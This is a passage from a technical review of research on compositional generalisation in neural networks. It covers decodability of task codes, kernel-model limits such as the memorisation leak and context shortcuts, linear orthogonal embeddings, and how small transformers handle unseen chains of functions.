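Decodability and success were very closely related. When the researchers varied the share of tasks held out in families with eight modules, a straight-line fit on decodability accounted for 94–100% of the variation in success, depending on how many modules a task could combine. When they instead varied the student's size, with 16 modules, the fit accounted for 84–93% across the six descriptions.

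The results were similar when the student received the code itself, so supplying a clean code is not enough to ensure generalisation. The code can be decoded perfectly from that input, but the deeper layers had lost it in students that failed to generalise.

A second theorem in the paper gives a reason to expect that the code can be decoded in some form. Suppose a student is right on more than 99% of cases across all tasks and inputs, and any two tasks give different answers on more than 20% of inputs. Then some procedure can recover the code from the task description at least 90% of the time. This is because if two tasks had the same description, the student would give the same answers for both, and would be wrong on at least one of them wherever they differ. But the theorem is about the description, not the student's activations, and the procedure needn't be linear. The evidence that the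 code appears in the activations in linear form comes from experiments.

### The test on image generators

Redhardt and colleagues then looked for the same relationship in four open image generators: FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. All four were available by early 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how later generators perform. The researchers wrote 27 families of prompts. One family described an animal with some food for eyes and an item of clothing, as in "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt."

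A separate vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the parts in each picture from a list of options. A picture counted as a success only if all its identified parts matched the prompt. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to identify the parts from the generator's activations, and tested them on combinations absent from the classifiers' training data. The researchers avoided layers with direct access to the prompt because the parts would have been easy to identify there.

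Families with higher decodability also had higher success rates. Decodability accounted for 49% of the variation between families for FLUX.1-dev, 50% for Stable Diffusion XL, 66% for Stable Diffusion 3.0 and 76% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The relationship is clear but much weaker than in the hyperteacher experiments. It is also weaker evidence about new combinations, because the researchers had no control over the generators' training data.

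Neither set of results shows that a linear code *causes* success. Good training may produce both, or some families of prompts may be harder in ways that lower both scores. In the image generators, the direction of cause could also be reversed, since the activations come from late layers while the picture is taking shape. If a generator leaves out the shirt, the activations may not encode a shirt for a classifier to find. One way to test the causal claim would be to replace the pattern for "panda" in the activations with the pattern for "zebra" and check whether a zebra appears in the same shirt. The paper reports no such experiment.

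### Why plain networks had failed before

These results seem to conflict with earlier work by Schug and colleagues, in which non-modular networks failed on tasks made from summed weights and large student networks did worse. The experiments differed in what the learner received, how it trained and how many tasks it trained on.

In the earlier work, the learner had to infer the code from demonstrations alone. In the later work, most students received the code or a direct transformation of it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a plain student that received examples as its description reached an R² of 0.97. But that student was a large network that learned to interpret the examples over many training tasks.

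Training also differed. Schug and colleagues used *meta-learning from finite data*, which trains a system to adapt to each task from a limited set of examples. A large student may be able to fit those examples in many ways that don't correspond to the teacher's modules. Redhardt and colleagues used ordinary training with an unlimited supply of inputs and found that larger students did better only when there were enough training tasks. Extra capacity can therefore be harmful in the first setting and helpful in the second.

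No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The amount of training data probably matters a lot, since a plain network can represent the solution but starts with less information about it than a network with modules built in. Redhardt and colleagues accept that a network's design affects how much data it needs.

A modular design doesn't guarantee an advantage either. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), a modular network with a special starting procedure generalised better than a plain network on two kinds of task. Without that procedure, it did worse than the plain network on one of the two, a regression task built from sine waves, because modular networks are hard to train.

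### Whether language has a special role

In the hyperteacher experiments, the instruction in words did no better than the bare code. Language had a larger role in Riveland and Pouget's *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (2024), which trained recurrent networks on 50 tasks from psychology and neuroscience. In one task, the network must respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli, or the weaker one in the "anti" version. Other tasks involve waiting, comparing or matching.

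Each network trained on 45 tasks and then attempted the other five without practice. A pretrained language model converted each written instruction into a list of 64 numbers for the recurrent network. Two control networks received task descriptions without language. One got a separate, unrelated list of numbers for each task, and the other got combinations of ten hand-made features, such as "choose the weaker".

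| Description of the task | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| An unrelated list for each task | 39% |
| Instruction, through GPT-2 | 57% |
| Instruction, as word counts | 64% |
| Instruction, through the largest GPT-2 | 68% |
| Instruction, through SBERT | 79% |
| Instruction, through a larger SBERT | 83% |
| Combinations of hand-made features | 88% |

SBERT is a language model with extra training on the meaning of whole sentences, and this training seems to have mattered more than size. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than a model with 4% as many. All these models are old, so the ranking may not apply to current ones.

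The best networks organized their internal activity by the parts of the tasks. The difference in activity between "choose the stronger" and "choose the weaker" was the same whichever of two senses the stimuli came through, even when one of the four tasks was left out of training. The network with the larger SBERT scored 82% on the omitted task. The network with the largest GPT-2 lacked this organization and scored 6%.

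Redhardt and colleagues reply that language isn't necessary, and that any description that preserves the information in the task code is enough. The 88% score supports the first claim, because the hand-made features did best without using language. When Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks of the same type, language and features scored about the same, at 71–72%.

The second half is too strong if read literally. An unrelated list for each task also preserves the information, since no two tasks share a list. But the list for a held-out task is new to the network, and nothing in training indicates which parts it refers to. The network must be able to *learn* from its training tasks how the description relates to the parts. All six descriptions in the hyperteacher experiments meet that condition.

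Riveland and Pouget found a partial remedy that fits this explanation. They built the description of a held-out task by adding and subtracting the descriptions of familiar tasks, such as "weaker, second sense" minus "stronger, second sense" plus "stronger, first sense". This raised the first control network's score from 39% to 60%. The same arithmetic worked much better on descriptions derived from language.

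Language probably helps most when there are few training tasks. A network trained on only 45 tasks has little chance to learn how "weaker" relates to "stronger", and a pretrained language model can supply that relation. The network can learn it even from a scrambled code when it trains on hundreds of combinations.

Words also helped when one network had to pass a task on to another. The first network worked out a task from feedback on its responses, then generated an instruction for a partner that had trained on all the tasks. The partner scored 93% with the instruction. It scored 31% when the researchers copied the first network's internal description into it, because the two networks had different weights.

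### Reusing frozen dynamics for a new task

Riveland and Pouget also found that their networks could learn new tasks by changing only their input weights. The recurrent connections, which determine how activity develops over time, stayed fixed. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, designed a system around this kind of reuse. It learns tasks one after another without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary networks trained this way often forget what they have learned.

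The modules are stages of a task, such as seeing a stimulus or responding in the opposite direction. A task model estimates the current stage from observations. A recurrent network has a separate set of weights for each stage and adds these sets together in proportion to the task model's estimates, so the task code changes as the task proceeds.

To test new combinations, Shan and colleagues trained the system on three tasks and then introduced a fourth.

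| Task | Delay to remember the stimulus | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First training task | No | Towards the stimulus |
| Second training task | No | Away from the stimulus |
| Third training task | Yes | Towards the stimulus |
| New task | Yes | Away from the stimulus |

This has the same structure as working out "jump green" from the other three scores. The researchers froze the recurrent network and updated only the task model, which had to learn the order of the stages. Accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials. Three other methods, which could change all their weights, reached 53–64% after 512 trials.

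The new system has one advantage in this comparison, because it has a separate set of weights for each stage while the other methods have to learn how to organise theirs. The other methods had also learned the three earlier tasks in sequence, so forgetting may have contributed to their low scores. The comparison included only one new task, which had two features with two values each. The hyperteacher students were tested on hundreds or more held-out combinations, but they trained on all their tasks together and received a full description of each new one.

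The system must also use its observations to tell the stages apart. The initial waiting period and the memory delay look identical, so the task model merged them into one stage. This did no harm here, but Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't separate two stages that look the same but require different computations. They suggest using the recurrent network's errors as an extra signal, since a large error in a stage that seems familiar would indicate that the stage is new.

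## Why separated features are not enough

The hyperteacher students that generalised well were also the ones whose activations let a linear formula recover the task code. But a clean, separate representation of each part doesn't guarantee that a learner will generalise. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses mathematically how a simple learner would use ideal representations. The learner can't generalise at all on some tasks. On others, it gets new combinations wrong even though its training data contain enough information to get them right.

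### Prediction by similarity

The learner is a *kernel model*, which compares each new input with every training example. The kernel, K, is a function that gives the similarity between two inputs. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples. Training adjusts the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, but never the kernel. The model is equivalent to a network with fixed internal features that learns only in its final layer. Very wide networks, and networks that start with large weights, behave roughly this way because training hardly changes their features.

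Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square. The model therefore can't use other information, such as a resemblance between two parts, and can generalise only through the parts that inputs share.

The push and jump scores from the start of the report are small enough to work through by hand. (This is an illustrative calculation and not an experiment from the paper.) Let similarity be 1 for identical tasks, s for tasks that share one part, and 0 for tasks that share none. The training scores are 3 for "push green", 8 for "jump red" and 5 for "push red". With s = 0.5, the weights have to satisfy

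- a₁ + 0.5a₃ = 3
- a₂ + 0.5a₃ = 8
- 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + a₃ = 5

The solution is a₁ = 3.5, a₂ = 8.5 and a₃ = −1. "Jump green" shares one part with "push green", one with "jump red" and none with "push red". Its predicted score is therefore 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 6, which is correct.

### What the model can do with a new combination

We can also read that prediction as a sum of word values. "Green" contributes 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 and "jump" contributes 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.25. The true values are 1 and 5, but moving 0.75 from every verb to every colour doesn't change any of the scores.

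Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that every kernel model of this kind works by such addition. Its output is a sum of values, one for each part or combination of parts in the input that also appeared in some training example. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. The model can fit any training data because it can give each complete training example its own value. A new pair has no such value, so the model can only add the values of its two parts. For a new combination of three parts, it can also add the values of any pairs that appeared in training.

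The theorem lets us sort tasks into those a kernel model might solve and those it never will. Lippl and Stachenfeld focus on three of these tasks.

In *symbolic addition*, each item has a hidden value, and the correct answer is the sum of two items' values. The push and jump scores are an example. The model can solve this task because the correct rule is itself a sum. It couldn't if the answer were the product of those values.

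In *context dependence*, one part of the input determines which of the other parts matters. Suppose a robot sorts objects of six colours and six shapes into a left and a right bin. If the instruction is "colour", the three warm colours go left and the three cool ones go right. If it is "shape", the three round shapes go left and the three angular ones go right. No sum of separate values for instruction, colour and shape can solve this, because the effect of "cool" depends on the instruction. But the model can learn values for pairs. A cool colour then counts towards the right bin when paired with "colour" and has no effect when paired with "shape". Similarly, an object's shape affects the choice only when the instruction is "shape". If every instruction has occurred with every colour and every shape in training, these pair values are enough to sort a new combination of colour and shape.

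This solution fails if the robot has to transfer what it learned from one instruction to another. Suppose "hue" means the same as "colour", but training never combines "hue" with blue or green. A person who noticed that the two words are synonyms could work out the missing combinations. The kernel model can't solve this version because it has no value for "hue" with blue, and the value for "colour" with blue doesn't help.

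The model cannot solve the third task, *transitive equivalence*, even in its simplest form. Six items belong to two classes, with A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the learner has to judge whether two items match. Someone who knows that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C. Suppose that training leaves out the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C. For each of these pairs, the model can only add a value for the first item to a value for the second. The scores of A–C and D–F therefore add up to the same total as those of A–F and D–C, since both totals contain the same four values. But A–C and D–F match and the other two pairs don't, so the model could get all four right only if the first total were higher, which no choice of values allows.

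The model can easily learn a very similar task in which the items have an order, so that A > B and B > C imply A > C. It can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other. Similarly, if each of two items has a hidden value of true or false, the model can learn "and" or "or", but not "exactly one of the two". The Boolean task algebra could handle that last rule only because its designers supplied it.

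### The memorization leak

The model may still fail in practice at a task it can solve in principle. With s = 0.4 instead of 0.5, the push and jump model still fits all three training scores perfectly, but its prediction for "jump green" falls from 6 to about 4.12.

This happens because the two parts that identical tasks share now account for only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 of their similarity of 1. The other 0.2 comes from the pair of parts as a whole, and the model uses it to store a little of each training score as specific to that pair.

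| Task | Value of the verb | Value of the colour | Value of the whole pair | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push green | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 3 |
| jump red | 3.06 | 3.41 | 1.53 | 8 |
| push red | 1.41 | 3.41 | 0.18 | 5 |
| jump green (new) | 3.06 | 1.06 | none | 4.12 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the *memorization leak*. The model has learned the right kind of rule, but its memory of the pairs accounts for part of what the words should account for.

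Word values alone could fit all three scores, so the leak comes from the training procedure rather than the data. When many settings fit the data, gradient descent in such a model ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which favours spreading a total across several weights. If the features have equal strength, a single weight of 3 has a square of 9, while three weights of 1 give the same total and their squares add up to 3. The model will therefore generally use a feature for the whole pair if one is available.

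For a larger family of addition tasks, the paper gives an exact formula. In one example, each of two items has a whole-number value from −4 to 4, which makes 81 pairs. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of p chosen values, and both the full set of values and the chosen set average zero. On all other pairs, the model's answer is the correct answer multiplied by

m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s).

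With s = 0.4, this gives the following results.

| Chosen values (p) | Training pairs out of 81 | Prediction as a share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 67% |
| 2 | 32 | 80% |
| 3 | 45 | 86% |
| 4 | 56 | 89% |

More training combinations reduce the error, but slowly. All of these training sets have both compositional and connected support, so the two conditions aren't enough to prevent the leak. According to the formula, whether the new pairs lie inside or outside the range of the chosen values also makes no difference, although people usually expect pairs outside it to be harder.

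The size of s depends on the network. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated the similarities inside networks with random weights and found that deeper networks emphasize the whole combination more. In the limit of infinite depth, a network of ReLU units represents only the whole combination. It then works as a look-up table, scoring perfectly in training but having no basis for predicting anything new.

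### The context shortcut

The sorting robot can also make a different error. Suppose that training leaves out every object that is both cool in colour and round. Of the 27 remaining kinds of object, 18 have a warm colour, so the answer to "colour" is usually "left", and 18 are angular, so the answer to "shape" is usually "right". The robot can ignore the object, answer from the instruction alone, and be right two-thirds of the time. It can then memorize the exceptions.

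This shortcut is wrong for every object left out of training, so the robot would do better by guessing. A cool, round object belongs on the right when the instruction is "colour" and on the left when it is "shape".

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested kernel models on three versions of this task, with different numbers of feature pairs left out.

| Feature pairs left out, of 36 | Training examples that the instruction alone gets right |
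|---|---|
| 9 | 67% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 1 | 51% |

Each model scored either 100% or 0% on the new combinations. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its similarities emphasized pairs of parts strongly relative to single parts. Models that failed had similarities that strongly emphasized the instruction alone and complete examples, as expected from a shortcut plus memorized exceptions. In the two easier versions, where the shortcut is much less useful, a far wider range of models succeeded. Small choices about a network's depth or type of unit can therefore determine whether it scores 100% or 0%. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this is why earlier studies disagreed about whether separated features help.

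A shortcut can even make an extra training example harmful. Suppose "push" scores −1, "jump" scores 1 and colour makes no difference. With s = 0.4, a model that has seen only "push red" and "jump red" predicts 0.67 for "jump green". If it also sees "push green", its prediction drops to 0.47. Green has now occurred only with a score of −1, so colour alone gets two of the three training examples right, and the model relies partly on colour. With s = 0.5, both predictions are exactly 1.

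### How closely image networks match the theory

To test whether ordinary networks make the same mistakes, Lippl and Stachenfeld turned the addition and sorting tasks into images. Each part was a picture from a certain category, such as a handwritten 7, and each input combined two or three pictures. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. They trained residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, and vision transformers on small colour photographs.

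A sum of values for familiar parts and combinations predicted the networks' answers to new inputs very well, even though the networks could in principle have computed almost anything. On the addition task, their answers were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts, although the pattern was noisier for residual networks and transformers. Larger training sets reduced the error, and so did moving the two pictures further apart. In the convolutional networks, the greater distance made the internal representation depend less on the whole pair. This effect was much weaker in the transformers. On the sorting task, all three kinds of network did better than chance in the two easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest one.

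The match is only qualitative, as the formula didn't predict the exact size of the convolutional networks' errors. Training considerably changed the similarities inside these networks, so they weren't true kernel models. Some plain ReLU networks didn't follow the rule about range. After training on all pairs that contained −4 or 4, they generalised perfectly to the values in between, where the formula predicts a leak.

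The theory also explains less about representations whose similarity depends on more than the number of parts they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 existing models designed to separate the factors of simple images, such as shape and position. None of them could support transitive equivalence, and sums described their average behaviour fairly well. But models with a higher value of s didn't have smaller errors on the addition task. Similarity in these models depended on much more than the number of shared parts, since nearby positions probably had similar representations.

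### Networks that change their features

Ordinary training can also build new features, which can let a network solve transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on this task. Networks with large initial weights hardly changed their features and failed on new pairs, while those with tiny initial weights had to develop their own features and generalised correctly.

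Networks that start with tiny weights tend to find solutions with few distinct features. They use one unit for both the pair A–B and the pair B–C, rather than a separate unit for each. That unit then has identical weights for A, B and C, so it also responds to A–C. In effect, the network has learned that the three items belong together, which the original representation didn't show. Convolutional networks could do this to some extent with handwritten digits, but only when the two digits were some distance apart.

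Learning new features didn't remove the context shortcut. The networks with tiny initial weights still failed when training left out all nine feature pairs, because the instruction was still just as good a predictor. A more flexible learner can learn rules that a kernel model can't express, but training doesn't push it toward them if a shortcut already explains most of the data.

### Directions at right angles

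Another way to study representations is to assume that a model generalises and ask what its features must then look like. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) do this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They study networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A linear formula then reads each concept, such as size or colour, from the embedding.

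They require these formulas to be correct for every combination of concepts after training on only some of them. They also require *stability*, which means that the formulas give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For concepts with two values each, they prove that each embedding must be a sum of separate contributions from its concepts, and that changing one concept must move the embedding at right angles to the direction that changing any other concept moves it.

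The table shows why the angle matters, using two invented sets of embeddings with two numbers per image. In both sets, changing from small to large adds (2, 0). Changing from blue to red also adds a fixed vector within each set, so every embedding is exactly the sum of a size part and a color part.

| | Blue | Red, at a right angle | Red, at a slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
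| Large | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

Suppose a size formula is trained on small blue, large blue and large red. Gradient descent eventually places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, here halfway between 0 and 2 on the first number. With red at a right angle, small red has a first number of 0, so the formula correctly classifies it as small. With red at a slant, small red has a first number of 1.5, so the formula misclassifies it as large. If the formula had been trained on small red instead of large red, it would have classified all four slanted embeddings correctly. With slanted embeddings, success therefore depends on which combination is missing from training, which violates stability.

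The two properties are also sufficient in this setting. This doesn't contradict Lippl and Stachenfeld, because Uselis and colleagues only ask the model to name each concept, and the right name for an object's size depends on its size alone. Values for single parts are enough for such a task. But a linear formula with only such values can't solve the robot's sorting task, or even fit its training data. The right-angled embeddings correspond to s = 0.5, where no part of the similarity is left over for memorizing whole combinations.

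Real models have these properties only in part. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image networks, sums of concept contributions accounted for about 40–60% of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. Their average similarity was about 0.1, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

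Uselis and colleagues then trained linear formulas on 10% of the combinations in each of three image collections and tested them on other combinations. Models whose embeddings were closer to perfect sums did better on the new combinations. This supports the theory, but the combinations were new only to the formulas, since the networks had already trained on huge collections of images. The theorem also assumes perfect stability, so it doesn't show how far a model can depart from that ideal before its accuracy drops.

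### When one more fact is enough

These results concern what a learner does after training. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) asks when the ability to combine parts appears, and why it can appear gradually, suddenly or not at all.

In Rydel's artificial worlds, each entity has a position that the network must learn, and each relation is a movement from one position to another. The relations might be "one block east", "one block north" and "diagonally across", where the third is always the same as the first two in sequence. The network learns from individual facts, such as that the bakery is one block east of the bank, without being told this rule. It is tested on diagonal facts that were missing from training.

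The training facts constrain some combinations of positions and movements more strongly than others. In the simplest network, each independent combination has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the facts constrain it, and its error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to that eigenvalue. A combination with a tenth of another's eigenvalue takes ten times as long to learn. If the eigenvalue is zero, the facts don't constrain the combination and its error never shrinks.

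Two kinds of failure can therefore look the same from outside. The network may still be learning a law that the facts determine, in which case more training will help, or the facts may not determine the law, in which case more training on them won't help. The second failure would happen if the known diagonals joined places that weren't on any known path of one block east and one block north. The network could then learn every fact perfectly without having to make the three movements agree.

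Rydel tested this in 200 worlds with networks of one, two and three layers. With 16 laws that the facts determined, the median time to learn a law in the one-layer network ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data. Deeper networks had a much narrower range, from 1,125 to 1,400 passes with three layers. The theory predicted these times almost exactly from the initial weights.

The second experiment began with facts that did not settle whether a law held, then added one diagonal fact to settle it. The third gave the network two separate maps that used the same relations, then added one fact to connect them. In both experiments, a copy of each network continued training without the extra fact.

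| Test of new inferences | Layers | With the linking fact | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonals retrieved | 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| | 2 | 100% | 3.2% |
| | 3 | 100% | 2.6% |
| Comparisons between maps, of 80 | 1 | 77.8 | 0.7 |
| | 2 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| | 3 | 80.0 | 0.0 |

This is the same effect as adding "push red" to the push and jump tasks. Before the network learned the linking fact, the whole second map could shift in any direction without contradicting anything it had learned. That one fact fixed the map's position and so determined all 80 comparisons.

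A single fact is enough to cause the change, but the change isn't quick. In the one-layer networks, a typical run needed about 24,000 more passes to get 72 of the 80 comparisons right. While the maps moved into place, the network got at least one previously learned fact wrong in 468 of the 600 cases, and it later recovered in all but one of them.

These networks are all linear, and addition is the only rule in their worlds, so the precise timing may not carry over to other systems. The difference between slow learning and missing evidence should, because it depends on what the facts determine rather than on the network.

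### Structured codes inside language models

Another weakness of adding up concepts is that the sum doesn't record how they fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so they would have the same sum. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether networks solve this by tying each word to a role, such as subject or object.

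The tested scheme gives every word and every role its own list of numbers. It multiplies each number in a word's list by each number in its role's list to make a grid of products, then adds the grids for all the words to get a code for the sentence. If "cats" is (1, 2), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then "cats" as subject gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), while "cats" as object gives (0, 1) and (0, 2). Swapping the subject and object of a sentence therefore changes its code, even though the lists for the words and roles stay the same.

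McCoy and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the internal activity of small networks that rearranged letters and of seven open language models. In the most detailed test, they replaced the activity of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, with the output of the equations while it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They also edited the representation of a sentence, for instance by moving "polite" from the object to the subject. On average across 31 kinds of edit, the model answered 90% of the time as if the original sentence had been changed.

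They then checked whether each pairing of an item and a role had its own unrelated code. They left out some pairings, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting the equations, then used the equations to predict the missing codes. In nearly all the letter networks, the predictions were much better than they could have been if the codes were unrelated. The networks evidently represent "C in third place" in a way that follows from how they represent C and third place elsewhere.

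The networks' own training included C in third place, and only the data used for the equations left it out, so this result doesn't show that the networks generalise to new combinations. The kernel models show that a model can have a regular code for familiar combinations and still perform poorly on unfamiliar ones. A regular code doesn't ensure correct reasoning either. GPT-OSS-20b solved only 76% of the logic problems, and scored about the same when the equations supplied its code.

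## Chains of functions in transformers

A computer program often applies one function to the result of another. It might sort a list of names, remove the duplicates and return the first one. In a chain like this, the modules are the functions, the task code is the ordered list of their names, and the combination rule is to apply them in that order. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small transformers can carry out chains they never trained on.

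Each network received the names of the functions and a string of letters. A *direct model* was trained to output only the final string, while a *step-by-step model* was trained to output the result of every function in order. For example, if the chain is "sort, shift" and shift moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, then for the string "dog" the direct model should output "ehp" and the step-by-step model should output "dgo", then "ehp".

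### Different chains with the same result

Pruthi and colleagues' main example uses three functions. *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order, *filter* keeps only the vowels, and *mode* returns the most frequent letter, or the first alphabetically if there is a tie. The table shows the result after each step for two strings.

| Chain | "banana" | "puddle" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → a | ue → e → e |
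| sort, filter, mode | aaabnn → aaa → a | ddelpu → eu → e |
| mode, sort, filter | a → a → a | d → d → nothing |

The first two chains give the same answer for every string, because sorting doesn't change which vowel is most frequent. Pruthi and colleagues call such chains *composition equivalent*. The third chain matches them whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so it is approximately equivalent. The three functions can be ordered in six ways, but the answer depends only on whether filter comes before or after mode.

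Suppose a model trains on "filter, mode, sort" and we test it on "sort, filter, mode". The test chain requires the same behaviour as the training chain. The model could have learned "find the most frequent vowel" as an indivisible routine, and would then only have to recognise that the new list of names refers to that routine. This is a kind of generalisation, but it doesn't require applying one function to the result of another. The formal definition of a compositional task family excludes such cases because it requires distinct codes to give distinct tasks.

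### Chains without equivalents

Pruthi and colleagues used two sets of six functions. The first set contains only substitutions, each of which replaces every letter with another according to its own random table. Different chains of these substitutions are almost never equivalent, and the researchers found no two that gave the same results on 1,000 strings. The second set contains sort, filter, mode, shift, concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which lists the letters of two strings without repeats). Many chains of these functions are equivalent.

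A chain uses each function at most once, so there are 30 chains of two functions and 720 chains of six. For each length from two to six, the researchers trained three-layer networks on a random 80% of the chains and tested them on the rest. An answer counted only if the whole string was correct.

Direct models learned their training chains perfectly and got 90–100% of the answers right when those chains were applied to new strings. They scored 0% on new chains of substitutions at every length, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same chains. Networks with 12 layers showed a similar pattern.

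The direct models scored zero on the new chains even though the training data contained enough information to work them out. For four substitutions A, B, C and D, training might include the chains "A, C", "D, C" and "D, B" but not "A, B". If "A, C" turns h into q and "D, C" turns m into q, then A must turn h into the same letter that D turns m into, because C never turns two different letters into the same one. So "A, B" must turn h into whatever "D, B" turns m into. The other three scores determined the score of "jump green" in the same way. A random 80% of the chains nearly always contains the three needed to work out a missing one.

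Their score rose from zero to almost perfect when the researchers padded every chain to seven places with a function that does nothing. A chain of six substitutions then has seven versions that give the same result, one for each place the extra function can go. When 80% of the padded chains are in the training data, the probability that the data includes none of a test chain's other six versions is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%.

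### How much equivalents help

To vary the number of equivalents directly, Pruthi and colleagues ran all chains of six string functions on 1,000 strings. They linked any two chains that gave the same result at least 1% of the time, and treated all chains linked directly or indirectly as one class. They started with a 50/50 split that kept each class entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They then gradually swapped chains between the two sets so that more test chains had equivalents in training.

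| Test chains with equivalents in training | Accuracy of the direct model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion. If an equivalent in training always gave a 78% chance of success, the score at 50% would be about 39%, but it was 10%, so one equivalent is evidently not enough. In a similar experiment with padded substitutions, models had to see four or five of the seven versions before they could handle the others.

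The researchers also varied how often two chains had to agree to count as equivalent. The scores at 1% differ a little from those above because they come from separate runs.

| Agreement required | Accuracy, 0% with equivalents in training | Accuracy, 100% with equivalents in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

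With the 95% requirement, two chains that agree on 90% of strings count as different, so one can be in training and the other in the test. The direct model still scores 84% on this split, which is supposed to have no equivalents. Removing only exact or nearly exact duplicates from a benchmark would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

These splits don't isolate equivalence perfectly. The chains in one class mostly end in union or concatenate followed by shift, while those in another mostly end in union followed by concatenate. Holding out a whole class therefore also holds out certain endings, which could lower the score by itself. The experiment with substitutions is better evidence, because its split was random and accuracy was still zero.

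### Where each function appears

Unfamiliar positions and neighbours can cause failures even without any equivalents. Pruthi and colleagues use the term *module coverage* for how often each function appears in each position and next to each of the other functions during training. Compositional support depends only on whether a function appears in training.

For one position, the difference between training and test is

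D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a function's share of that position in the test chains, q is its share in training, and the sum runs over all functions. Suppose that filter comes first in 90% of test chains and 10% of training chains, and sort comes first in the rest. Then D = 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. It is zero if the shares are identical, and infinite if a function comes first in some test chains but never in training. The researchers average D over all positions and use the same formula for pairs of neighbouring functions.

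The researchers then biased the choice of chains so that half the functions were common in a given position in training but rare there in the test, and the other half were the reverse. Accuracy fell steadily as this difference between training and test grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. The strongest bias also reduced the number of distinct training chains from 360 to 50. When the researchers corrected for this, the effect of position became smaller but remained significant for the string functions, and barely changed for the substitutions.

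Position affects even a model that writes out every step. To take the third step, the model has to find the third name in the list and apply that function to the second result. If filter was rarely third in training, the model may not have learned to do this for filter. Encoding the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions made step-by-step models less sensitive to the shift, especially on substitutions. Changes in neighbouring pairs did little harm on substitutions unless some pairs were missing from training altogether.

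Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models did poorly on chains with many more or fewer active functions than in training. All these chains had seven places, so changing the number of active functions changed how often the do-nothing function occurred in each place. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) also reports that small transformers' performance on new combinations in tasks like SCAN dropped sharply when coverage was insufficient, while the number of layers hardly mattered.

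A model that writes out its steps may not follow them. On the string functions, step-by-step models sometimes wrote an incorrect intermediate string and then the correct final string. This never happened with the substitutions, where no shortcut was available. A score based only on final answers can overstate how well a step-by-step model carries out a chain.

Long chains also give errors more chances to accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested larger language models on calculations in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. A formula based on accumulating noise in the attention mechanism matched the models' accuracy well. The paper presents accumulating noise as a better explanation of such errors than a limit on what transformers can compute.

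### A test on real programs

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama3-8B, an open language model from 2024, as it predicted the outputs of programs. The programs came from *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of programming contest problems. It includes several people's solutions to the same problem, which should give the same outputs even though the code differs.

The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on four solutions to each of the nine problems, a second copy on four solutions to each of five of the problems, and a third on none of these solutions. They filled out the training sets with other programs so that all three copies trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on the held-out solutions rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly otherwise.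 Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model hadn't simply memorised which outputs belong to which name.

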